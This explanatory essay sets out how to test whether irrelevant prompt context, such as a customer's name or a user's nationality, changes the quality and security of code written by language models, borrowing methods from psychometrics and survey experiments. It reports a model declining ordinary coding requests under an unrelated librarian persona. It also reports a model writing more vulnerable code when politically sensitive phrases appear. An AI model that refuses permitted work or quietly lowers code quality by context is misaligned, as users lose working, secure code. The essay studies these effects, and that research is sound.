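# Testing whether irrelevant prompt context changes the quality of AI-written code

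## What is being tested and the terms needed

Large language models write computer programs from instructions in ordinary language, called a prompt. Besides describing the task, a prompt often includes other details, such as which customer wants the program, who is typing, and what the program is for. Many of these details are irrelevant to the code. For example, a function that checks passwords should behave the same way and resist the same attacks whether its users belong to a choir or a rowing club.

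A model may still write better code for the choir, because it computes its answer from every word of the prompt, relevant or not. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model learns in training which kinds of wording tend to occur with which kinds of answer, so the framing of a request can affect the code even if the model understands nothing about the person making it. Much of the current interest goes back to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), in which the security company found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases by default and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

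### A constructed example

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a model writes less secure code for hunters than for chess players. The researcher collects 200 coding tasks, such as a login page or a form for uploading photographs, and writes two prompts for each. One asks for the program "for a chess club" and the other "for a hunting club", but the prompts are otherwise identical. The model writes 10 programs for each prompt, which makes 2,000 per club. The researcher then checks the programs for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, and finds them in 400 of the chess-club programs (20%) and 480 of the hunting-club programs (24%).

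The chess club is context A and the hunting club is context B. Each is a *context condition*, meaning one version of the extra wording, which the researcher applies to every task. The two prompts for a task are *matched prompts* because they differ only in the context condition. The *scorer* is whatever turns a program into a quality score. It can be a set of unit tests (small checks that run the code on known inputs), an attempted attack, a static analyser (software that looks for bad patterns in code without running it), a human reviewer, or another language model.

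The extra wording can go in the request or in the *system prompt*, text that a developer places before the user's messages to set the model's role. CrowdStrike put it in the system prompt, adding phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan" to a one-line description of a coding assistant.

The test uses ten programs per prompt because a language model can produce a different program each time it is given the same prompt. The model builds its text piece by piece and normally draws each piece at random from a list of likely candidates. This is *sampling randomness*, and its size depends on the task. When Deaconu and colleagues repeated identical prompts, their quality measures changed by 1.23% on average between runs on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest puzzles, and by 26.56% on SWE-bench Verified, where the model repairs faults in real software projects.

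### Four explanations for the gap

The model may write worse code for hunters, perhaps leaving out the check on uploaded files slightly more often when the word "hunting" is in the prompt. But three other explanations would fit the same two percentages.

A scoring error could produce the four-point gap even if the code is equally good in both contexts. Suppose that 20% of programs in each context are vulnerable, but the scorer wrongly flags 5% of the secure hunting-club programs, perhaps because it reacts to a variable named "rifle". Of 2,000 hunting-club programs, it would flag the 400 vulnerable ones and 80 of the 1,600 secure ones, for a total of 480, or 24%.

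Scorers of code quality are imprecise. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a comparison in which the static analyser Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of programs and a rival, CodeQL, flagged 9.1% to 17% of the same code. A scorer that errs at the same rates in both contexts is fairly harmless here, since it can shrink a real gap in quality but cannot create one. Errors that depend on the context are a bigger problem because they can create a false gap. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, a study in which they told models the user's nationality, gender and experience. The models sometimes answered partly in the user's native language, and the extra text may have distorted the line counts used in a maintainability score.

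Missing programs can also create a gap. Models refuse some requests, respond to others without writing the code, and sometimes reach their output limit before they finish. Suppose that the model would write equally secure code for both clubs but declines 333 of the 2,000 hunting-club requests, all of which it would have answered securely. The 400 vulnerable programs are now 24% of the remaining 1,667, rather than 20% of 2,000. This example is extreme, but large losses do happen. Gupta and colleagues had to exclude 19.6% of one model's outputs, mostly on hard problems.

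Counting a missing program as a failure can lower the average score even when the code that does get written is no worse. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus a system prompt that described a research librarian and contained no instructions for handling coding requests. The average share of tests its answers passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. Twelve of the 60 answers contained no code at all. If each of those scored zero, the other 48 averaged about 0.84, so roughly two thirds of the drop came from missing code.

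The difference could also be due to chance. With one program per task, the same rates would mean 40 vulnerable programs against 48. A rough calculation that treats every program as an independent draw gives that gap a standard error (the typical size of its random variation) of about 4 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 4 points. With 2,000 programs per club, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, and chance becomes a poor explanation. A proper calculation would also account for the similarity between programs written for the same task.

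More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and their effects can cancel out. For example, a real gap in code quality might not appear in the results because the model refuses the requests on which it would have done worst.

### Which details count as irrelevant

*Irrelevant context* means words in a prompt that do not change what counts as a correct, secure and maintainable solution to the task. The three main kinds are the topic or customer (like the two clubs), the identity of the user (as in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues), and the stated purpose of the program (such as a school exercise or a product demonstration). Other wording can also qualify, as when Deaconu and colleagues varied the manner of asking from flattery to threats without changing the task.

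In practice, the context is irrelevant if a careful reviewer would accept a good program written for one context for use in the other, after changing only the name at the top of the page. For most tasks, the choice between a chess club and a hunting club passes this test. It might fail for a membership database, because a hunting club may want to store firearm licence numbers, which need more protection than chess ratings.

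Real studies run into the same difficulty. CrowdStrike describes all its added phrases as irrelevant to the coding tasks, but they include "for a financial institution" and "in a highly sensitive environment", and a reviewer could reasonably hold code for a bank to a stricter standard. The user's experience is also a borderline case, since writing plainer code with more comments for a junior developer may be good service. A stated purpose can be the hardest to classify, because "a script that only I will run, once, on my own laptop" needs less security.

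Instructions about the solution itself are relevant context. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), a study of AI-written extensions for the Chrome browser, found that many extensions were insecure when the prompt gave a general instruction to write code that works "correctly and securely", but it reports better practice when the prompt spelled out requirements such as checking where inputs come from. This difference is not a bias, because the model received a fuller description of the job.

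### What "better code" means

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, lists nine characteristics. Research on AI-written code uses a few of them. *Correctness* is whether the program does what the task asks, which researchers usually check by running tests. *Security* is whether the program withstands attacks. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) distinguishes security from correctness and notes that working programs often contain vulnerabilities, which makes them hard to find by ordinary testing. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) define *maintainability* in *Beyond Functional Correctness* as how easily people can understand, modify and extend the code. *Style* covers conventions such as naming and layout. Kadam counts it as part of maintainability, while Gupta and colleagues score it separately.

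A program can do well on one of these dimensions and poorly on another. Kadam cites BaxBench, a set of tasks in which the model writes the server side of web applications. Attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. Kadam also cites a study of C# tasks where the correlation between correctness and structural quality was 0.075, close to zero.

Some of the reasons are mechanical. A program that does nothing is trivially secure, so a context that led the model to leave out the upload feature would lower correctness and improve the security score. Extra input checks make a program safer but also longer, and static analysers tend to flag more issues in longer programs. Huang and colleagues analysed 65,663 Python programs from 73 models. In correct solutions by the model Qwen3-235B-A22B, the analyser Pylint flagged an average of 5.19 issues per program on easy tasks and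 13.87 on hard ones, but the number of issues per 100 lines fell from 45.68 to 33.78. The code for hard tasks is therefore worse by the first measure and better by the second.

The choice of tasks also limits which measures of code quality can change. Those 65,663 programs solve contest puzzles, which give an attacker very little to exploit, and the security scan found almost no problems in them. If context made no difference to security on puzzles like these, that would be weak evidence that it makes no difference in the code for a login page.

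### Ability and unfair questions

A similar problem arises in school testing. If one group of students scores lower than another on the same test, either that group knows less about the subject or something in the test puts it at a disadvantage. We can't tell which from the total scores alone.

*Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write biology tests, describes a real 20-question test about homeostasis (how bodies keep conditions such as temperature stable) on which men averaged 12.70 and women 11.92. The analysts compared men and women with similar overall scores on each question and found no question that significantly favoured either group. They concluded that these two groups of students differed in how well they understood the topic. By contrast, a maths question about tipping a waiter is unfair however the groups compare overall, because a student who is still learning English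 may know "tip" only as the end of an object and get the answer wrong despite being able to work out a percentage.

A student's *latent ability* is what the student truly knows. Nobody can observe it directly, so a test score is an estimate of it. A question shows *differential item functioning*, or DIF, when people with the same latent ability but from different groups have unequal chances of getting it right ("item" is the testing term for a question). This definition comes from Columbia University's *Differential Item Functioning*, a guide for health researchers. DIF is one way to violate measurement invariance, the requirement that a test measure the same thing in every group, as *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains it.

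In the club experiment, a coding task corresponds to the question and a context condition corresponds to the group. The latent ability is the model's underlying capacity to write secure code in that context. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) already applies this reasoning to language models. It uses test questions that exist in several languages, adjusts for some languages being harder for the models overall, and tests whether a particular question still becomes noticeably harder or easier in translation. The same method applies with clubs in place of languages and coding tasks in place of test questions.

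Different patterns can produce the same average. The four-point gap could mean that the vulnerability rate rises by 4 points on each of the 200 tasks, or that it rises by 40 points on 20 tasks, perhaps all those that handle uploaded files, and not at all on the other 180. The *average shift* is 4 points in both cases. Only the second pattern contains *task-specific shifts*, which are the differences between each task's change and the average shift, and a developer would want to know about those 20 tasks. Shifts can also cancel out. *Checking Equity* includes simulated data in which two groups have identical distributions of total scores even though two of the 20 questions show DIF.

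DIF is a reason to review a question, but it doesn't prove that the question is unfair. On a Czech medical school's admission test, women did better than men on a question about childhood illnesses. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about these illnesses. Similarly, a difference in the code for the membership database might be fair if it exists because a hunting club needs something different.

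DIF analysis compares each question with the rest of the test, so it can miss an unfairness that affects every question equally. If a scorer marked down all hunting-club programs by the same amount, no single task would stand out, and the error would look just like a real drop in average quality.

### Why one program is not enough

If the club's name is removed from a vulnerable program in the experiment, the probability that it came from a hunting-club prompt is 480 out of 880, or about 55%. If the gap is real, the hunting-club prompts led to about 80 more vulnerable programs than the chess-club prompts did, but nothing in the code shows which 80. CrowdStrike, which found a larger gap, similarly cautions that the model does not write insecure code every time a trigger word appears, and that the difference lies in the "long-term average".

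So a developer who tries each prompt once learns very little about the effect of the context, even if they read both programs closely. The average difference still matters to anyone who generates code in bulk. At these rates, 100,000 programs requested for hunting clubs would include about 4,000 more programs with vulnerabilities than the same number requested for chess clubs.

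## Measurement invariance applied to a model that writes code

If the hunting-club programs score lower, either the model is less able to write secure code in that context or the score depends on something besides ability. Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, has a formal condition for telling these apart. William Meredith stated it in 1993:

F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

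X is the score, F is its distribution (how probable each possible score is), and the vertical bar means "given". The formula means that if we know a respondent's ability, learning their group doesn't change our prediction of the score. Thissen notes in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis* that Meredith credited the formula to Mellenbergh, who used it in 1989 to define an unbiased test question.

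Suppose one model has the same ability when it writes for chess players as another has when it writes for hunters. Under measurement invariance, both have the same chance of succeeding at any given task, such as producing a secure login page. Scores can still differ between the two contexts. If a model's ability is lower when it writes for hunters, its scores will be lower too, even if the test is invariant.

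### Three levels of invariance

Full invariance is a strict requirement, so psychometricians also use weaker versions. These come from factor analysis, which explains a set of scores in terms of a few underlying abilities. In the simplest case, the score on a task equals an intercept, plus a loading times the ability, plus noise. Suppose the score is the percentage of attacks that a program withstands. An intercept of 50 and a loading of 10 would mean a model with ability 0 scores 50 on average and a model with ability 1 scores 60.

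*Configural invariance* means that the same tasks reflect the same abilities in each context. It would fail if the upload form task reflected skill at checking inputs in the chess context but mostly reflected how the model handles weapons in the hunting context. With configural invariance alone, an evaluator can say that the same kinds of ability are at work in both contexts but can't compare any numbers between them.

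*Metric invariance* also requires equal loadings, so one more unit of ability raises the score by the same amount in both contexts. An evaluator can then compare differences, such as whether one model's lead over another is larger for hunters than for chess players. Similarly, a rise of 10 degrees Celsius is also a rise of 10 kelvins, although the readings on the two scales are 273 apart.

*Scalar invariance* also requires equal intercepts, and an evaluator needs it to compare averages. If the upload form's intercept were 50 for chess and 44 for hunting, the hunting-club code would score 6 points lower at equal ability. *Strict invariance* also requires equal noise.

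Factor analysts usually test all the loadings together and then all the intercepts, while DIF analysts check one question at a time. Thissen concludes that the two traditions share an underlying idea. An unequal intercept on one task corresponds to *uniform DIF*, in which the task is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability.

### An equation for the shifts

The coding tasks are the items, the context conditions are the groups, and the respondent is the model under a given context. The same model therefore counts as two respondents if it writes code for chess players in one condition and for hunters in another.

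This mapping is not perfectly clean. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) points out that a prompt is both the measuring instrument and part of the respondent, with nothing in it to separate the two. The words "for a hunting club" could make the question harder, or they could make the model worse at answering questions in general. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation whose PrismEval method comes up again under tests for DIF, likewise treats prompts as changing task difficulty and model capability at the same time. The following equation has a term for each:

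logit P(success) = ability of the model + average shift for the model in the context − difficulty of the task − task-specific shift for the task in the context

The *logit* of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. Here "success" means a program without vulnerabilities. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so its logit is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

The chess club is the baseline, so both of its shifts are zero. A model with ability 1.39 succeeds 80% of the time there on a task of difficulty 0. If the upload form has difficulty 1, the logit falls to 0.39 and the success rate to 60%.

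Now suppose the hunting club shifts the logit by −0.23 on average. On the task of difficulty 0, the logit becomes 1.16 and the success rate 76%. On the upload form, the logit becomes 0.16 and the success rate 54%. If the upload form also has a task-specific shift of 0.60, which the equation subtracts as it does difficulty, the logit drops to −0.44 and the success rate to 39%.

The average shift was −0.23 logits on both tasks, but this was a drop of 4 percentage points on one and 6 on the other. Equal shifts in logits are unequal in percentage points unless the tasks are equally difficult, so a claim that context affects all tasks equally should specify the scale.

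The equation has no loadings, so it assumes that every task responds equally strongly to ability in every context. This builds in metric invariance. *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews models that can relax this assumption by letting the loadings differ between groups as well.

### Why the split needs a rule

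The data do not determine how to divide a change between the average shift and the task-specific shifts. The equation subtracts one from the other, so adding the same constant to the average shift and to every task-specific shift leaves every predicted success rate unchanged.

Take the version of the club experiment in which only the 20 upload tasks suffer. Let every task have a success rate of 80% for the chess club. For the hunting club, the 180 other tasks stay at 80% and the upload tasks fall to 40%, which gives the overall 76%. In logits, the total change is 0 on the 180 tasks and −1.79 on the 20. At least three descriptions fit:

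| Rule for the split | Average-shift term | Task-specific shift, 180 other tasks | Task-specific shift, 20 upload tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific shifts sum to zero | −0.18 | −0.18 | 1.61 |
| The 180 other tasks are anchors | 0 | 0 | 1.79 |
| One upload task is the anchor | −1.79 | −1.79 | 0 |

*Anchor tasks* are tasks the analyst assumes have no task-specific shift. In the last row, the hunting club makes the model much worse in general but also makes 180 tasks easier by exactly enough to compensate. No amount of data from this experiment would count against this explanation, absurd as it sounds, because the total change for each task (the average-shift term minus the task-specific shift) is the same in all three rows.

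Comparisons between tasks also survive. The upload tasks fell by 1.79 more than the others under every rule.

In school testing, the choice of anchor can change the practical conclusion. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) gives an invented example in which pupils from the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school answer three arithmetic questions. Questions 2 and 3 have the same difficulty relative to each other in both groups, but question 1's difficulty relative to them differs between the groups. An analyst could anchor on questions 2 and 3 because they are the majority, or on question 1 because both groups have learned subtraction. The two analyses fit the data equally well, but at one pass mark, half of the secondary pupils pass under one analysis and about 10% under the other.

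A wrong anchor also leads to more false alarms in the search for unusual tasks and makes real DIF harder to detect, according to *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021).

When nobody knows which items are safe anchors, an analyst can instead assume that many of the item-specific shifts are zero, without saying which. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Statistical Analysis of Large-scale Item Response Data under Measurement Non-invariance* for PISA 2022, the international comparison of 15-year-old students. They allow that every question may have DIF in at least one country. Among the descriptions that fit the data equally well, they look for the one in which the most question-country pairs have a shift of zero. They consider this reasonable because the test's designers try to write questions that work the same way in every country.

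The same assumption would select the middle row of the table. It is plausible if the hunting club affects only one kind of task, but much less plausible if the club's name makes the model write slightly shorter and less careful code on every task. Wallin and Huang stress that the response data alone can justify neither this assumption nor the sum-to-zero rule.

The sum-to-zero rule is the natural choice for measuring how much worse the code is across these 200 tasks, because it makes the average-shift term the average of the shifts on all of them. Under an anchor rule, that term is the shift of the anchor tasks, which is zero in the middle row even though the hunters received 80 more vulnerable programs.

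### How matching on total score hides the average shift

Classical DIF analysis matches people on their total score, as in the biology test, so that the analyst doesn't mistake a difference in what the groups know for bias in a question. The matching also removes any shift that all questions share, which may be the effect the evaluator is looking for in the club experiment.

Suppose the hunting club lowers the share of secure programs from 80% to 76% on every task. An analyst sorts the programs into ten batches per club, each with one program for each of the 200 tasks, and treats each batch as one test-taker. The chess batches contain about 160 secure programs each and the hunting batches about 152. The analyst then compares chess and hunting batches that both scored 156. Because their totals are equal, a hunting batch that does worse on some tasks must do better on others, so the average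 difference across tasks is zero however large the effect of the context. The analysis correctly finds no DIF, but this does not mean the context has no effect.

Matching also distorts the results when only the upload tasks suffer. A hunting batch that reaches 156 despite its poor upload forms must have been unusually lucky on the other tasks. After matching, the hunting club therefore appears to do about 35 points worse on the 20 upload tasks and about 4 points better on the other 180, which the context didn't affect. Wallin and Huang say the matching score serves as the anchor, and here the anchor includes the affected tasks. Analysts can fix this by removing suspicious tasks from the matching score and rerunning the analysis. That doesn't help with a uniform shift, because no task looks suspicious.

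Psychometricians have known about this limit for decades. Bechger and colleagues quote Scheuneman, who wrote in 1981 that the average bias becomes part of the apparent group difference and "what remains to be detected is only the variation across items".

Dhar and colleagues met the same difficulty with language models when they compared test questions across languages. They write that matching on ability is ill-defined in their setting because the language itself changes overall performance. They compared how the questions ranked in each language instead of running a classical DIF test. A club's name could also change overall performance.

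### When the experimenter assigns the context

Schools have to match students on ability because they can't give the same student the test once as a member of each group. An evaluator can give the same language model both prompts, so there is no earlier difference in ability to remove. Any difference between the upload forms it writes for the two clubs comes from the wording or from chance.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, by Sühr and colleagues, argues that machine learning has an advantage over psychology because researchers can change the input directly and observe the result. They can also start each run fresh, without the memory and learning effects that complicate repeated tests on people.

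Matching on total score is therefore unnecessary for establishing cause, and it can distort the result. The context partly determines the total score, so holding that score constant removes part of the effect. A medical researcher would make a similar mistake by comparing only treated and untreated patients who were equally ill at the end of the trial.

Clinical trials offer a better model. In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) analysed 24 randomised trials that compared SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, with a placebo. The trials measured depression on a 17-item scale, with items such as low mood, guilt and insomnia. The researchers split the drugs' effect into an average across items and each item's deviation from that average. They describe the deviations as equivalent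 to uniform differential item functioning (DIF) caused by the treatment.

The average effect was −0.20 on the logit scale, where a negative number means fewer symptoms. The item effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, almost as large as the average effect. The drugs had a larger effect on six items that psychiatrists already used as a shorter scale, and this accounted for about half of the variance between items. For a new symptom of a similar kind, the plausible range ran from −0.58, a large benefit, to 0.17, a slight harm. An evaluator of code can likewise report the average shift and its spread over tasks, and then check whether something like file uploads explains the spread.

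A simple difference in success rates also avoids assumptions about ability. The 2025 paper *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* shows the risk of such assumptions in a simulated experiment where a treatment raised a hidden trait by 2 on average. A statistical model based on the assumption that the effect was the same for everyone became substantially biased when the effects varied mildly from person to person.

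Even when researchers assign the context, its wording might affect the scorer rather than the code. Meredith's condition therefore applies to the scoring too, with code quality in place of ability.

### What one model cannot show

Ten programs per prompt are ten draws from one respondent, the model, rather than answers from ten respondents. We can use them to estimate how often the model succeeds on a given task in a given context. More draws make that estimate more precise but add no variation in ability.

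Factor analysis needs such variation because it relies on correlations. If students who do well on one algebra question also tend to do well on the others, the questions probably reflect a common ability. With separate draws from one model, a lucky draw on the login page does not help predict the next draw on the upload form, so the expected correlation between tasks is zero however able the model is. The loadings therefore cannot be estimated, and the configural and metric levels of invariance cannot be tested.

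Data from one model in two contexts cannot test the equation. The 200 tasks yield 400 success rates, and the equation has 400 free values to fit them with: one ability, one average shift, 199 difficulties and 199 task-specific shifts (under the sum-to-zero rule, the last value in each set follows from the rest). It would therefore fit any result perfectly. Five models would yield 2,000 rates against 408 free values, since each model has its own ability and average shift but all five share the difficulties and task-specific shifts. The equation could then fail to fit, for instance if the hunting club context made only one model worse at writing upload forms.

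Some researchers treat repeated runs of a model as a population. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times, keeping its earlier answers in the conversation. They dropped 18 items because the answers never varied. An item about being inventive had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in a human sample, so the trait explained about 6% of the variance in GPT-4's answers and 36% in the human answers. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

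Another approach is to create "respondents" by giving the model different personas. This would be a poor choice here because a persona is itself context, and its effect on the code is unknown.

Using many models is better, but it is unclear what a representative sample would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which descend from a few original models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models and left out factor analysis for this reason.

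An evaluator can still study a single model by measuring its total change on each task, along with the average and spread of those changes, but the findings apply only to that model.

### Do methods from human testing transfer?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI, because designers calibrate each test on a particular human population and its scores may mean nothing outside it. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which has no pulse even though the monitor may show a number.

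Good evidence supports this for personality and attitudes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which the same model produced nearly opposite personality profiles when the prompts were paraphrased. Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores for sexism and racism with their behaviour when writing reference letters or recommending neighbourhoods. Models with higher scores did not show more bias in these tasks, and sometimes showed less.

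One reply is that an evaluator can borrow the method without believing that models have human traits. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses psychometric terms only for systematic patterns in a model's output and makes no claim about inner states. Borrowing is even easier to justify for code, because the evaluator takes the reasoning about groups and items but not the human questions. The gap that Jung and colleagues found between questionnaire and behaviour can't arise in the same form, since writing the code is the behaviour of interest. Sühr and colleagues themselves recommend adapting psychometric methods to build tests for AI.

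Their objection still partly applies to the word "ability", because there may be no single capacity for secure coding behind all 200 tasks. Sühr and colleagues distinguish *reflective* measurement, in which an underlying trait causes the scores, from *formative* measurement, in which the scores make up the quantity, as prices make up a price index. An evaluator who doubts that there is one underlying ability can treat the vulnerability rate as a formative index and still claim that hunters get more vulnerable code on these tasks.

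However, an index depends on its mix of items. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test for language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average favours models that are good at law. In the club experiment, 20 of the 200 tasks involved uploads and the gap was 4 points. If 100 of the 200 had involved uploads, the same behaviour would have produced a gap of 20 points.

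## Writing matched prompts that differ only in irrelevant context

The researcher can attribute the gap between the two clubs to the word "hunting" only if nothing else differs between the prompts. Economists who study discrimination in hiring have the same problem. In a *correspondence audit*, they send employers invented job applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's name, and count the replies to each version. Because the applicants are invented, they can't differ in ways the economists didn't write down.

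Software engineers use a related technique, *metamorphic testing*, for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, or none, and checks whether the prediction holds. For example, a route planner should give the same distance from Lyon to Paris as from Paris to Lyon if every road on the route is two-way, and the tester can check this without knowing the distance. In the club experiment, the prediction is that swapping the clubs doesn't change the quality of the code. This prediction is about vulnerability rates, so a single pair of programs can't refute it.

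### Building a pair step by step

The researcher first writes the task text and then keeps it unchanged. For the photo upload, it might be "Write a PHP page that lets members upload photographs and view them in a gallery." The text shouldn't list the necessary security checks, because the model may then include them for both clubs, leaving no difference to measure. It also shouldn't suggest an insecure method. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) followed both rules when they wrote 165 Python tasks for *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* For example, they asked for text in "a visually bold style" and let the model decide how to produce it.

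The researcher should also choose the tasks before seeing any results. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants on simulated users, uses 100 programming problems from a pool of 200. It includes 54 of them because a trial run had shown a difference in correctness between a user persona and a neutral prompt. As the paper notes, the resulting set can't show how common such differences are, though the method is sensible for finding interesting conversations.

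The context then goes into one slot in a fixed template. A script should fill the slot, because people who write 400 prompts by hand will introduce other differences, such as adding "please" to some of them. A word-by-word comparison of the two prompts for each task should show only one difference, "chess" in one prompt and "hunting" in the other.

The phrases should match in grammar and length. Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A rare place name can have several times as many tokens as a common one, so the researcher should count tokens as well as words. Grammar is easy to get wrong when a template has optional parts. CrowdStrike's template had one slot for the customer and another for a place or political group, and its total of 121 combinations suggests that either slot could be empty. With only the second slot filled, the system prompt would describe an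 assistant that "generates code based in Tibet". If the code got worse, the cause could be the mention of Tibet or the odd wording.

Next, the researcher shuffles all 4,000 requests and sends each one in a new conversation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that companies update their models without changing the names. He cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If the chess requests went out on Monday and the hunting requests on Thursday, an update on Wednesday would look like an effect of hunting. When the requests are shuffled, an update affects both clubs' requests about equally.

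The model version and its settings should stay fixed throughout, including the temperature (which controls how random the output is), the limit on output length, and how much the model reasons before it answers. The reasoning setting made a large difference in Kaplan's experiments, where he trained a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An effect of context could likewise show up only with reasoning off, so both settings are worth testing if the budget allows.

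### Defending the claim of irrelevance

Mentions of banks or junior developers are the obvious borderline cases, but even a phrase that looks harmless can carry information. Political scientists have studied this in survey experiments, which randomly assign people to different versions of a survey (EGAP, *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*). In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. They then asked about ten background facts, such as the country's region, religion and oil reserves ten years earlier. In the basic version of the survey, the two groups gave different answers on all ten. People who read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with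 the United States.

Changing a person's name can have the same effect. Dafoe and colleagues also repeated a study in which a welfare applicant was named either Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of how good a worker the applicant was made people's other assumptions about the two women more alike, but people still made different assumptions about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

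"Hunting club" might similarly suggest a small rural group with no technical staff. If the model writes weaker code because of that guess, the researcher can still conclude that the phrase made the code worse, because hunters' passwords need the same protection as chess players'. But the result wouldn't show that the model is biased against hunters as such.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three ways to stop people from assuming background details that the scenario didn't state. Telling them that the scenario was general and not about a real country didn't help. Giving details about alliances and trade made the groups' assumptions more alike on those subjects and closely related ones, but not on religion or oil. The most effective method was a story in which chance decided whether the country stayed democratic. A gunman shot the president, and the army took over only if the president died.

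A prompt could borrow this idea: "We build the same website for every club in town. This week's customer, drawn by lot, is a hunting club." But a model may treat the clubs alike because of the first sentence. The result would then be weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary requests.

For most purposes, it is more useful to ask developers directly whether the requirements differ. Suppose ten developers each read 40 of the prompts, half for each club, without knowing what the study is about or seeing both versions of any task. They rate from 1 to 5 how strict the security needs to be, and write down any requirement that follows from who the customer is. This gives one rating for each of the 400 prompts. If ratings typically vary by about 1 point, the standard error of the average difference between clubs is about 0.1, so a difference of 0.3 would stand out. One rating per prompt is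 too few to judge individual tasks, but the written comments can help. If a developer mentions firearm licence numbers, the researcher should rewrite the membership database task or analyse it separately.

A written specification, identical in every prompt, can answer many of these questions. It might state that the site is open to the public, stores names, email addresses and passwords, and will be maintained for years by volunteers who know PHP. Without these facts, the model has to guess, and the club's name may influence the guess. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how surrounding project code affects security, checked whether a model could work out the security requirement for each of 145 tasks. The task description and the file to be edited were enough for only 38 tasks. Another 99 also needed relevant code from elsewhere in the project, and for the remaining 8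 even that was not enough.

The specification should describe the situation and let the model choose the defences. It also helps to run the experiment both with and without the specification. If the four-point gap disappears when the specification is added, the model was probably inferring missing requirements from the club's name. That conclusion doesn't hold if the specification makes nearly all the code secure, because that leaves no room for a gap.

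Some user descriptions should change the code, however the task is specified. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) ties each persona to requirements for the task and checks whether the program meets them. The coding personas in *PersonaChatBench* have 31 specific needs, in areas such as documentation and code structure. A model that gave all these users the same program would do a worse job.

### What to compare the prompts with

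Many studies compare a prompt that has the context with one that has nothing in its place. This mixes the effect of the particular customer with the effect of naming any customer. Suppose the researcher also requests every program without naming a customer, and 17% of those programs are vulnerable. Compared with this baseline, the hunting club appears to add 7 percentage points, but the chess club, at 20%, also adds 3. Naming any club makes the prompt longer and gives the model an audience to write for, which might lead it to add features and so create more places for mistakes.

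Survey researchers face this problem in *list experiments*, which ask people how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones. One group's list includes an extra, sensitive statement, and the increase in that group's average is supposed to show how many people agree with it. *Placebo Statements in List Experiments* (Ostwald and Riambau, 2019) found that the longer list could raise the average by itself, though only among people with little education.

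Something similar may happen with code. When Gupta and colleagues described the user to GPT-OSS-120B, it solved a larger share of problems with all 18 descriptions. The descriptions covered three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience, so the improvement is hard to attribute to any particular nationality, gender or level of experience. A bare prompt can also produce fewer usable programs. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 424 security-sensitive tasks. With a minimal system prompt, 338 of the outputs were refusals or other invalid output. With more structured instructions, the number was between 37 and 52.

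Extra text doesn't always matter, however. Yu and colleagues inserted an example of insecure code into the material the model saw, and the share of programs that worked but were exploitable rose by 6.3 points. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised it by only 0.6 points. This second comparison lets them attribute the change to the insecure example.

The equivalent in the club experiment is a *neutral context* of equal length, which the chess club already provides. But chess may have an effect of its own, for instance if the model associates it with clever users. In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2021) recommend averaging over many neutral texts when nobody knows what effect a neutral text has. They generated 5,000 for their own experiments. The researcher could add a choir, a rowing club and a gardening society to the chess club. Keeping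 the prompt with no customer still helps show whether hunting makes the code worse or chess makes it better.

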